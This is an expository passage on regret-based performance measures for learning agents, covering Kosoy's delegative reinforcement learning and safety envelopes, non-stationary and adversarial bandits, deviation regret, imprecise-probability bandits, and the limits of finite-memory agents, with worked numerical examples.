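In delegative reinforcement learning, one of Kosoy's proposals, the agent sometimes passes control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor's choices which actions are safe. Cohen and colleagues describe her result for environments with finitely many, fully visible states. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there, and its total regret stays finite if the advisor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

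The critic objected that an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't judge an agent's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would have to continue whenever it was in control. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that imitates the advisor would write an explanation before building one. The critic saw this as requiring the agent to be transparent, and Kosoy replied that her setup would produce the transparency without a separate technique.

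Kosoy also considered building optimism into the prior. This proposal multiplies each environment's weight by $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the agent's regret in that environment and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. The agent's policy and the weights depend on each other, so the designer has to find a consistent pair. For the two buttons with $\beta = 5$, leaving out a small random perturbation that Kosoy adds to the policy, one solution gives environment 1 a probability of 99.3% and makes the agent press A. A mirror-image solution makes it press B with equal confidence. The agent has no evidence for either solution, which supports the critic's complaint that the method assumes a friendly world without giving reasons.

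The critic preferred to start from physics, where laws are the same everywhere and the effects of a local action usually stay local and fade. Kosoy accepted these principles as reasonable and took several of them to mean that the world is effectively reversible for an agent that doesn't apply too much optimisation power.

Her later proposal, the expanding safety envelope, makes safe exploration a step-by-step procedure. Each hypothesis in the prior comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state, meaning they don't reduce the reward attainable in the long run. The agent explores using only actions it knows to be safe. What it learns may rule out some hypotheses, which can add actions to the safe list, and the agent then explores with the longer list. For example, a robot may know that a corridor is safe but not which of two doors will lock behind the robot. If it finds a building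 plan in the corridor showing that the left door doesn't lock, it can rule out the hypotheses on which that door locks and then explore the room behind it.

The procedure fails if the agent reaches a state where it knows of no safe action, as happens immediately with the two buttons. Kosoy argues that a designer can efficiently check whether the procedure will succeed for a given prior, although checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard. For rich priors, she expects agents to identify new safe actions only approximately, and guarantees for agents that sometimes take risks are likely to be intractable.

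Learning can be slow even in environments without traps. In Kosoy's example, a terminal gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has entered an unknown 20-bit password, and 0 until then. The agent can always start again after a wrong attempt. An agent that knew the password could enter it in 20 steps, but one that doesn't needs about 520,000 attempts on average, or ten million steps. The password takes only 20 bits to describe, so no bound that grows polynomially with description length and diameter can hold for all environments of this kind. Kosoy suggests treating the password as part of the environment's randomness, so that the agent used as the benchmark doesn't know it either.

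## Regret when the environment changes or fits no hypothesis

Kosoy kept regret informative in the password example by not giving the benchmark the password. Analysts must also decide what information to give the benchmark when the environment keeps changing, because an agent that makes no mistakes can then still do worse than a well-informed benchmark at every step.

### Coins that someone keeps replacing

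In Kumar and colleagues' coin-replacement example, let $q$ be the probability that someone swaps a given coin before a toss, and let each new coin's bias come from the uniform prior.

If $q = 1$, both coins are new at every toss. Past tosses then give no information about the current coins, so every agent earns an average of 1/2 per toss. A benchmark policy that is given the current biases tosses the better coin and earns an average of 2/3. Every agent therefore has an expected regret of 1/6 per toss, however long it runs.

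For smaller $q$, learning helps. After one head, the chance that the same coin lands heads again is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{q}{6}$. An agent that stays after heads and switches after tails gets heads on its second toss with probability $\tfrac{7}{12} - \tfrac{q}{12}$, which falls to 1/2 as $q$ rises to 1. The benchmark still earns 2/3 for every $q$, because each coin's bias is uniformly distributed at every step. Its lead over the agent includes both losses from what the agent could have learned but didn't and losses from what no agent could have known.

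When coins are replaced, average reward also depends on how fast an agent learns, which it doesn't with two permanent coins. If a coin lasts 1,000 tosses on average, an agent that needs 500 tosses to judge each coin wastes much of the coin's lifetime.

### Dynamic regret

The benchmark that knows the current biases defines dynamic regret. Liu and colleagues write this and several other benchmarks in one form. Let $R_{t+1,a}$ be the reward that action $a$ would give at the next step, and let $\chi_t$ be the information available to the benchmark at step $t$. The benchmark's total reward is

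$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1,a} \mid \chi_t\right]\right].$$

For dynamic regret, $\chi_t$ is the reward distribution that applies at the next step. For the coins, this means their current biases.

Liu and colleagues object that this benchmark can be far above what any agent can achieve, even when the environment is almost stationary. They modify their earlier bandit, in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the second arm's reward resets at random to 0 or 1. A reset now happens with probability $q$ before each step, and the second arm gives the same reward between resets. At $q = 1$, the best agent earns 0.8 per step and the dynamic benchmark is 0.9, as before. The benchmark is also 0.9 for every other $q$.

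They also criticise weak regret, whose benchmark is a single fixed action chosen with knowledge of the initial reward distributions. If $q = 0$, this benchmark earns 0.9. For any positive $q$, however small, it earns only 0.8, because in the long run the second arm gives a reward of 1 only half the time. An agent that follows the second arm's changes can then beat the benchmark by a wide margin.

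It is possible to work out what the best agent earns between these extremes. After a 1 from the second arm, the agent stays until that arm pays 0. It then plays the first arm and checks the second again on the $k$th step. The chance of finding a 1 on that check is $s_k = \tfrac12(1-(1-q)^k)$, and a run of ones lasts $2/q$ steps on average, so the average reward is

$$\frac{0.8(k-1) + 2s_k/q}{k + 2s_k/q}.$$

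With $q = 0.01$, it is best to check about 43 steps after the last 0. When $q$ is 1/4 or more, checking is not worthwhile.

| Reset probability $q$ | Best agent | Dynamic benchmark | Weak benchmark | Benchmark that knows both arms' past rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.880 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 0.834 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.838 |
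| 1 | 0.800 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.800 |

The last column uses the replacement benchmark that Liu and colleagues suggest. Here $\chi_t$ contains the rewards of all arms up to step $t$, extended backwards as if the bandit had always been running. At $q = 0$ this record is enough to determine the second arm's reward exactly, and at $q = 1$ it is no use for predicting the next step, so the benchmark matches the best agent in both cases. For $q$ between 0 and 1, the benchmark has an advantage over the best agent, because the agent sees only the rewards of the arm it plays.

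The same problem arises when rewards drift smoothly. In another of their examples, the first arm's mean is fixed at 0.8, and the second arm's mean follows a random process around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The dynamic benchmark earns about 1.07 per step. If the second arm's mean at each step is independent of its earlier values, no agent can earn more than 0.8 per step on average. By a general theorem for bandits with resets, the per-step gap between the dynamic benchmark and the usual stationary one approaches the expected value of the largest mean minus the largest expected mean as every $q$ approaches 1. For two uniform coins, this gap is $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$, as in the replacement example.

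Dynamic regret can be larger still under an extreme but formally valid description of the bandit, in which each reward distribution puts all its probability on the reward that actually occurs. For two fair coins, the dynamic benchmark then receives the better of the two outcomes in every round, which averages 3/4 per round.

A poor choice of hidden variable can also produce a poor agent. Liu and colleagues consider versions of Thompson sampling that track the current value of a changing mean. When $q$ is close to 1, such an agent believes that the second arm has about a 1/2 chance of paying 1, so about half the time it draws that value and plays the arm. It earns roughly 0.65 per step, while always playing the first arm earns 0.8. Their alternative, predictive sampling, draws a possible sequence of later rewards and acts as if it were known. If a reset comes before every step, knowing later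 rewards doesn't help predict the next one, so the agent plays the first arm.

### When a bandit is stationary

A definition based on changes in the reward distribution can classify the same bandit as both stationary and non-stationary, as the example with resets showed. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, calls a bandit stationary if its sequence of rewards is exchangeable, where each entry in the sequence lists the rewards of all the arms at one step.

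Requiring exchangeability was still too strict. Suppose two fair coins land independently at odd steps but always land the same way at even steps. The pairs of results are not exchangeable, yet an agent that sees only one coin per step cannot distinguish these coins from two fair coins that always land independently.

Liu and colleagues later defined a bandit as stationary if the joint distribution of rewards for any list of actions doesn't depend on the distinct steps at which the agent takes those actions. They proved that a bandit meets this condition exactly when there is a bandit with exchangeable rewards that no agent could distinguish from it.

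Coin replacement shows how the test works. Two consecutive tosses of coin 1 both land heads with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1-q}{12},$$

while for tosses two steps apart the second term is $(1-q)^2/12$. With $q = 1/2$ the probabilities are 14/48 and 13/48, so the bandit is non-stationary. They are equal at $q = 0$, where nobody replaces the coins, and at $q = 1$, where replacement leaves nothing to track. In the theory of random processes, by contrast, a process is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its probabilities unchanged. Coin replacement has that property for every $q$.

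The definition classifies an environment as stationary or non-stationary, but doesn't measure how much an agent has to keep learning. For example, if an agent knows the payoffs of a bandit's two arms and knows that they will swap at step 100, the bandit is non-stationary but the agent has nothing to learn.

### Payoffs that follow no pattern

Regret analysis can also work without any assumption about how rewards arise. The standard setting is the adversarial bandit problem, described as a rigged casino, where an agent must randomise so that the owner cannot predict its choices.

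Besides randomising, the agent has to shift its probabilities towards actions that have paid well, but not so fast that the owner can exploit it. If coin 1 always pays and coin 2 never does, an agent that picks between them with equal probability loses an average of half a unit per step compared with the best fixed action.

Suppose first that the agent sees the payoffs of all $K$ actions, including those it did not choose, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let $G_i$ be the total payoff of action $i$ so far. The agent chooses $i$ with probability $e^{\eta G_i}/W$, where $W = \sum_j e^{\eta G_j}$ and $\eta$ controls how strongly it favours actions with higher totals. If $\eta = 0.024$ and one action's total is 100 higher than another's, the agent is about 11 times as likely to choose the first.

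The proof follows the growth of $W$. If the agent's expected payoff at some step is $g$, Hoeffding's lemma shows that $W$ grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta g + \eta^2/8}$. It starts at $K$ and ends no lower than $e^{\eta G^*}$, where $G^*$ is the total for the best fixed action. Taking logarithms gives

$$G^* - G_{\text{agent}} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\tfrac12 T \ln K} \quad \text{for } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}.$$

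For two coins and 10,000 tosses, this bound is about 59 heads. It equals the bound for Thompson sampling when the agent sees both coins, but that bound applies to regret averaged over a prior, while this one holds for any sequence of payoffs.

An agent that sees only the result of the coin it tosses can estimate the missing payoffs. It credits the chosen coin with its payoff divided by the probability of choosing it, and credits the others with 0. If the agent tosses coin 2 with probability 0.1 and it pays 1, coin 2 gets a credit of 10. Over many choices, the credits are right on average. The resulting algorithm is called Exp3, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ on its pseudo-regret, or about 167 heads here.

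Assuming so little about the environment means using a weaker benchmark. Suppose coin 1 gives a reward of 1 only at odd steps, and coin 2 only at even steps. Each coin alone earns an average of 1/2 per step, so an agent that earns 1/2 has no regret relative to the best single coin, even though alternating between the coins would earn 1.

### Bounding how much the rewards change

If rewards change slowly, guarantees against a fixed action also limit dynamic regret. Let $\mu_{t,a}$ be the mean reward of action $a$ at step $t$, and measure the total variation by

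$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a |\mu_{t+1,a} - \mu_{t,a}|.$$

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi, who introduced this analysis in 2014, restart Exp3 at regular intervals. Divide the run into blocks of length $\Delta$. If the means change by $v$ in total within a block, the action that was best at its start is never more than $2v$ worse than the current best. Following that action through every block therefore loses at most $2V\Delta$ overall. Exp3 loses at most $\sqrt{2K\Delta \ln K}$ more in each of the $T/\Delta$ blocks. Choosing the best $\Delta$ and ignoring rounding gives

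$$\text{dynamic regret}(T) \le T\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{\Delta}} + 2V\Delta = 3\,(VK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Suppose there are $K = 2$ coins, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ tosses and a total variation of $V = 1$, as when one coin's bias drifts steadily from 0 to 1. The best blocks are about 5,600 tosses long, and the regret bound is about 33,000 heads, or 0.033 per toss. Besbes and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $(VK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on every bandit with that much variation.

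When both coins are new at every toss, $V$ is about $0.47T$ and the bound exceeds one head per toss. Regret can never be that large, so the bound is uninformative and consistent with the unavoidable regret of 1/6 per toss. The objection from Liu and colleagues does not refute the bound, but how the analyst describes the environment affects $V$ too. If their second arm resets at every step, its expected variation is 1/2 per step when the analyst uses its jumping mean and zero when the analyst treats it as a fair coin.

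### When the environment reacts

If payoffs depend on the agent's earlier choices, as in the rigged casino, the best fixed action in hindsight is an ambiguous benchmark. Ordinary regret uses the payoffs from the history the agent produced.

Suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that uses "tit for tat", which means the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

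An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round. Given the opponent's actual moves, defecting would have earned 5, so its ordinary regret is 2 per round. An agent that always defects earns 1 per round after the first and has no regret, because cooperating against a defector would have earned 0. An algorithm with vanishing ordinary regret therefore ends up defecting almost all the time.

In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by always taking some fixed action, taking into account how the environment would have responded. By this measure, the defector has a regret of about 2 per round, and the cooperator does as well as any fixed action can, apart from a small first-round gain.

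No algorithm has vanishing policy regret in every environment, because in some, such as the two buttons, one wrong press lowers all later rewards. But if the environment responds only to the agent's last few actions, Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm. The agent repeats each chosen action for a block of steps and treats the block's average reward as the reward for that choice. Against tit for tat, only the first round of each block depends on the previous block. With a suitable block length, this effect is small and the agent still makes many choices, and policy regret over $T$ steps grows roughly in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

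### Regret from wherever the agent is

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose a criterion called hindsight rationality for agents that cannot go back and try again. The idea comes from earlier work by Dustin Morrill and others on games. An expanded paper with the same title, by Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), adds an experiment and proofs about estimation.

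Both papers describe the environment by the same general rule $\rho$ as Kumar and colleagues, and call it a "history process". However, Elelimy and colleagues reject average reward as a general score. They argue that if an agent cannot return to earlier situations, a high average may only mean that it was lucky in where it ended up.

The agent summarises the history in its own state. It has a set $\Pi$ of policies, which here map each agent state to action probabilities, and a learning rule $\sigma$ that picks a policy from $\Pi$ at every step. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to these policies. It might change the action in one state or replace every policy with the same fixed one.

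The analyst then takes each history that the agent actually reached and asks how much better it would have done over the next $m$ steps by applying the deviation from there on. The average of these differences is the deviation regret:

$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1} \gamma^{i-t} R_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), H_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1} \gamma^{i-t} R_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, H_{t-1}\right] \right).$$

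An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this quantity approaches zero for each of them. Discounting restarts at each history, so late situations count as much as early ones.

With $m = 1$ and fixed actions as the deviations, deviation regret is ordinary regret. A longer horizon lets the comparison include the environment's reaction. If the agent that always defects against tit for tat started cooperating, it would get 0 once and 3 in every later round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an unlimited horizon, its discounted total would be 27, compared with 10 if it continued to defect. Deviation regret therefore detects a mistake that ordinary regret misses, and it is already positive with a horizon of two rounds.

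Unlike policy regret, deviation regret does not penalize the agent at every later step for an early choice that was irreversible or greatly reduced its reward. Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states and $\gamma = 1/2$. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the initial state and 1 in the other, and switching gives a reward of $-10$. Staying in the initial state forever is worth 4. Once the agent has left, staying in the other state is worth 2, while switching back is worth $-10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = -8$. An agent that left and then stays in the other state therefore has no deviation regret from that point on. Switching back becomes worthwhile only if $\gamma$ exceeds 11/12.

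### Testing hindsight rationality

Elelimy and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, on a simulated swimming robot. They removed the usual resets, so the task never restarted, and trained agents from 10 random seeds for 50 million steps each, with common default settings. Every agent improved at first, but all ten had failed by about 20 million steps.

To find out whether the agents could have behaved better, they saved each agent's network at different points in training and used the saved policies as deviations. For each agent, they picked the best saved policy and sampled its returns from various points in the agent's history. After an agent had failed, the saved policy almost always did better than the agent, so the network could represent a better policy than the one it had after training.

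The experiment shows that deviation regret can be positive when learning breaks down. But the paper plots returns without giving a number for the regret itself, and the failure was already clear from a fall in average reward. The comparison adds evidence that the network's size was not the cause. Neither paper offers an algorithm with a proof that its deviation regret vanishes.

An agent can in principle estimate deviation regret from its own experience, without simulating the deviation. It weights each observed return by how much more likely the deviation was than the agent to take the same actions. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if every action always has probability at least $c > 0$. However, over a horizon of $m$ steps the weights can be as large as $c^{-m}$, so with $c = 0.1$ and $m = 10$ a single return may be multiplied by ten billion. Their published algorithm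 also subtracts in the opposite order from the definition, which reverses the sign of the estimate. The convergence proof has a gap because it treats errors at successive steps as a martingale, although nearby returns share rewards. Applying the same inequality separately to each set of steps spaced $m$ apart repairs the argument but requires more data.

Deviation regret also doesn't rank agents. In an example from the paper, an agent's first action leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent in the easy world will probably earn more reward, but only because of an uninformed first choice. Its deviation regret shows how well it has adapted to that world, and can't be compared directly with the regret of an agent playing Go. Elelimy and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that leaderboards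 may still need expected reward.

A related weakness of deviation regret is that a disastrous choice can barely affect it in the long run. An agent that presses the wrong one of the two buttons has deviation regret at the first step but none later, because no policy can earn more than 0 after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an unlimited horizon, its deviation regret after a million steps is 0.0001. Elelimy and colleagues suggest slowly lengthening the horizon to give agents a reason to leave places where they can't learn, but this helps only if they can leave.

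### Hypotheses that leave something open

The benchmarks above let an analyst do without a correct model of the environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, instead allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis about a series of coin tosses may give each even-numbered toss a 0.7 chance of heads and leave the odd-numbered tosses unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, and the guarantees for Bayesian agents usually require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. The real world is too complicated for an agent to have a hypothesis that is both complete and true.

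Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values an action by its worst expected reward over the set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the older theory of imprecise probability, where a closed convex set $\kappa$ of distributions is called a credal set. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a, b)],$$

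where $b$ is the unknown state of the world.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a \$100 bet on either colour from the first urn more than the same bet on the second. No prior explains this, because the expected payoffs of the red and black bets on one urn always add to \$100. Suppose the credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6. Each bet on that urn is then worth \$40, and each bet on the first is worth \$50. Randomising can help here as well, since choosing a colour for the second urn by a fair coin flip wins with probability 1/2 whatever the mixture.

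### A regret bound for the worst case

In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, each arm $x$ has a fixed credal set $H(x)$ that the agent doesn't know. At every step, nature may pick any distribution in the set, depending on the history and the chosen arm. Regret compares the agent with the reward that the best arm guarantees:

$$\text{total regret}(N) = N \max_x \min_{P \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] - \min_{\nu} \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right],$$

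where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways nature may behave within the credal sets.

A repeated game with unknown payoffs is a special case. Suppose a website shows each visitor an advert for ice cream or soup, and learns afterwards whether the visitor was hot or cold. Nobody can predict the mixture of visitors. The ice cream advert earns an average of 1 from hot visitors and −1 from cold ones, while the soup advert earns an average of 0 from hot visitors and 0.5 from cold ones. Showing ice cream with probability 0.2 earns an average of 0.2 from either kind of visitor, so it guarantees that average for any mixture, and no other probability guarantees more.

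The website has to learn the four payoffs. Let the agent have $k_1$ actions and nature $k_2$, with rewards between −1 and 1. Kosoy quotes a theorem by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband that bounds regret for an algorithm called Game UCB, whatever nature does:

$$\text{total regret}(N) \le 4\sqrt{k_1 k_2 N \ln(2k_1k_2N^2)} + 2.$$

The algorithm estimates the payoff of every pair of actions and adds a margin that shrinks as the pair occurs more often. It then plays the strategy that would guarantee the most if these optimistic payoffs were correct. As long as no optimistic payoff is too low, the strategy's guarantee under those payoffs is at least the game's true value. The agent can therefore fall short only when the optimistic payoff for a pair that occurs is too high. Because each occurrence reduces that pair's margin, the margins add up to a total that grows like $\sqrt{N}$, apart from the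 logarithm.

For the website, the regret bound after a million visitors is about 43,600, or 0.044 per visitor. The expected average reward is therefore at least about 0.156, even if the mix of visitors changes in response to the adverts in the worst possible way.

This guarantee is modest, because an agent that earns 0.2 per visitor has no regret even if every visitor is hot and always showing ice cream would earn 1. Kosoy notes that for games with few actions, an adversarial bandit algorithm has a better bound, which doesn't grow with the number of nature's actions. Exp3, one such algorithm, has a bound of about 3,300 for the website, and its benchmark is the best fixed advert in hindsight, which always earns at least 0.2 per visitor. O'Donoghue and colleagues nevertheless found that their algorithm often did better than Exp3 in experiments. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, can have regret that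 grows only logarithmically when a suitably defined gap between the best option and the rest is positive.

Imprecise bandits are more useful when there are infinitely many arms and the reward can change abruptly from one arm to the next. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights. Residents take a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. A small change in one light might send everyone to the beach. Adversarial methods for infinitely many arms work only if the reward varies regularly between arms, for example linearly. Kosoy requires only the set of possible responses to vary regularly, and proves a regret bound that grows like $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithmic factors.

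The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations on the average outcome, like the fixed total number of trips. Inequalities are often much harder to learn from. If a hypothesis says only that an arm's mean reward is at least 0.4, the arm may yield 0.9 for a year before it falls to 0.4, so the agent learns little about the guarantee from good results. The agent must also observe more than its reward. If it observed only the reward, an equation would either fix the mean reward, which gives an ordinary bandit, or leave it completely open.

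The designer must still decide how much each hypothesis leaves open. If the credal sets are too narrow, the true environment may lie outside all of them, and the bound no longer applies. The bound always applies if they include every possible distribution, but the benchmark is then only the reward that some arm can guarantee in the worst case. Kosoy's result also covers only bandits, where the available arms and their credal sets don't depend on the agent's past actions. She leaves environments with a lasting state to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover traps.

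## Agents too small to learn their environment

Most of the guarantees so far let the agent's memory keep growing as it runs, if only to store larger counts. A real agent has fixed memory and fixed computing time per step. With too little of either, it can have permanent regret even in an environment that never changes, has no traps and would be easy for a larger agent to learn.

### Agent state and information capacity

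Kumar and colleagues call the summary of history that an agent keeps its agent state, $U_t$. The agent chooses its action from this state alone, and then computes the next state from the old one, its action and the new observation:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid U_t), \qquad U_{t+1} \sim \psi(\cdot \mid U_t, A_t, O_{t+1}).$$

The function $\psi$ is the update rule. If the agent drops information from its state, it can recover that information only by observing it again. For a neural network that learns as it runs, the state includes the current input, all the network's parameters and any past examples the agent has stored.

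The information capacity of an agent is an upper limit $C$ on the entropy $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$ at every step. The entropy of even a simple statistic can eventually exceed this limit. If a coin has a uniformly random bias, the number of heads in $n$ tosses is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n$, so its entropy is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 bits after a million. An agent with a fixed capacity therefore can't keep the exact average of its observations forever, and a computer that stores the average as a floating-point number rounds it.

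A limit on computing time restricts capacity less directly. A network with $N$ parameters of $K$ nats each can hold at most $NK$ nats, and each update takes longer as $N$ grows. Kumar and colleagues expect trained networks to retain far less than $NK$ nats from their data. They also concede that an agent could in principle keep its whole history on a disk and read only a few entries per step. Such an agent would need little computation and have no entropy limit. In practice, finding the useful entries takes more computation as the store grows.

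Older work on small agents limits the number of memory states, which are the values the agent state can take. Having only two memory states limits the entropy to 1 bit, but an agent state with at most 1 bit of entropy can have many more than two possible values. For example, a memory with 1,000 possible values has only 0.18 bits of entropy if it holds one value 99% of the time and is equally likely to hold any of the others the rest of the time. More importantly, a clock adds nothing to $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$ because the designer knows what it will show at each step, even though a machine needs more and more memory to keep counting.

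### Predicting a bit that flips

In an example from the monograph, an agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next bit at each step, earning a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first bit is random. After that, each bit differs from the last with a fixed probability $p$ that the agent doesn't know. The prior over $p$ is uniform.

A benchmark predictor that is given $p$ repeats the last bit if $p$ is below 1/2 and predicts the opposite if $p$ is above 1/2. It is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which averages 3/4. An agent with unlimited memory can estimate $p$ more and more accurately, so its regret goes to zero.

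Kumar and colleagues then limit the agent to 1 bit. They state that its best strategy is to store the last bit and predict from it and the prior mean of $p$. Under the uniform prior this mean is 1/2, so the agent has no reason to expect a flip rather than a repeat. Whichever it predicts, it is right half the time on average, the same as if it ignored the bits.

A different one-bit agent does better. (The calculations for this example, here and below, are not in the monograph.) This agent stores its current guess. It keeps the guess after a success, and after an error it switches with probability 1/2. If the last guess was right, the guess it keeps equals the last bit, so it is right again with probability $1-p$. After an error, the new guess is equally likely to be the last bit or its opposite, so it is right with probability $\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 p = \tfrac12$. The long-run share $c$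 of correct guesses therefore satisfies

$$c = c\,(1-p) + (1-c)\cdot\tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1}{1+2p}.$$

Averaging over the prior gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{1+2p} = \frac{\ln 3}{2} \approx 0.549.$$

The monograph's claim is therefore wrong for a uniform prior, though it holds for some other priors. For example, if the designer knows that $p$ is below 1/2, an agent that repeats the last bit matches the benchmark exactly. The monograph also describes its own agent inconsistently. The formula has the agent predict a flip whenever the mean of $p$ exceeds 1/2, but the text below the formula has it predict a flip with probability equal to the mean. With a mean of 0.7, the first agent is right 70% of the time on average and the second 58%.

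The half-switching agent gains when flips are rare and loses when they are common. It is always right at $p = 0$, but right only a third of the time at $p = 1$, where the benchmark never errs. Every agent with two memory states and a fixed rule has this weakness. Solving for its long-run behaviour gives a share of correct guesses of the form

$$\frac12 + \frac{c_0\,(1-2p)}{2(1+\rho p)},$$

where the rule determines the constants $c_0$, between $-1$ and $1$, and $\rho \ge -1$. This can exceed 1/2 on only one side of $p = 1/2$. The best such agent switches after an error with probability 0.37 instead of 1/2, and it is right 55.2% of the time.

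### Why one bit is too little

Kumar and colleagues are right that regret persists in this example. To match the benchmark, an agent has to make the same guess on almost every step, so its state has to determine that guess. The state also has to record whether $p$ exceeds 1/2, because the agent needs this for its next guess. Whichever side of 1/2 $p$ is on, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the benchmark's guess. The guess and the side are therefore two independent fair bits, and a one-bit state that determines the guess cannot also record the side.

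The agent can't recover the side from the next observation either. Comparing that observation with the old guess only shows whether the guess was right, and the benchmark is right 3/4 of the time on average on both sides.

Fano's inequality, which relates errors to missing information, gives a numerical bound for this sketch. On average over time, an agent whose state has at most 1 bit of entropy guesses differently from the benchmark on at least 11% of steps. Even if all of these disagreements occurred when $p$ is close to 1/2, where a wrong guess loses little, the agent would still lose 0.006 per step. The argument covers agents with many memory states and agents with clocks. For an agent with two memory states and a fixed rule, the exact loss per step is much higher, at $0.750 - 0.552 = 0.198$.

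An agent with two bits of memory can do considerably better by storing the last two observations and predicting that whatever just happened, a flip or a repeat, will happen again. It is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which averages 2/3.

### What a finite memory can learn

Statisticians worked out the limits of small memories around 1970. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) consider an agent that sees independent observations from one of two known distributions, $\mathcal{P}_0$ or $\mathcal{P}_1$, and has to say which. The prior probabilities are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$. The agent has $m$ memory states, a fixed update rule that may use random numbers, and a fixed answer for each memory state. With unlimited memory its error rate would go to zero. Hellman and Cover prove that with $m$ states the lowest achievable long-run error rate is

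$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest likelihood ratio $\mathcal{P}_0/\mathcal{P}_1$ that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. The formula holds only if $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least the prior odds in favour of the distribution that is more likely a priori. If it is smaller, the memory can't hold enough evidence to outweigh the prior, and the agent does best to name that distribution every time.

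For two coins with biases $p > q$ and equal priors, the formula reduces to a simpler one, which Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz give in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*:

$$P^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

If the biases are 0.7 and 0.4, $\gamma$ is 3.5, and the lowest error rate is 35% with two memory states, 13% with four, 1.2% with eight and less than 0.01% with sixteen. Coins with similar biases are much harder to tell apart. With biases of 0.52 and 0.50, the lowest error rate with sixteen states is still 35%, and reducing it to 1% takes 116 states, or about 7 bits.

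A counter with $m$ positions comes close to these limits. It moves up one position after heads and down one after tails, and the agent names the coin with the larger bias when the counter is at the top. At either end, a toss that would move the counter away does so only with a small probability. The counter therefore spends almost all its time at the two ends, and getting from one end to the other takes a net $m-1$ contrary tosses. Reducing the probability of leaving an end lowers the error rate, but if that probability is zero, the counter stays at whichever end it reaches first. In general, as Hellman and Cover note, no rule attains the limit exactly.

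An agent that can't use random numbers has no simple way to make such rare moves. Suppose one coin has a bias of 0.999 and the other 0.25. With random numbers, each additional memory state divides the lowest achievable error rate by about 55. Berg and colleagues' bound implies that without them, the factor is at most about 3.2 once there are many states. Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any pair of distributions, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of random numbers, however large the memory is. The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the pair, and Berg and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large.

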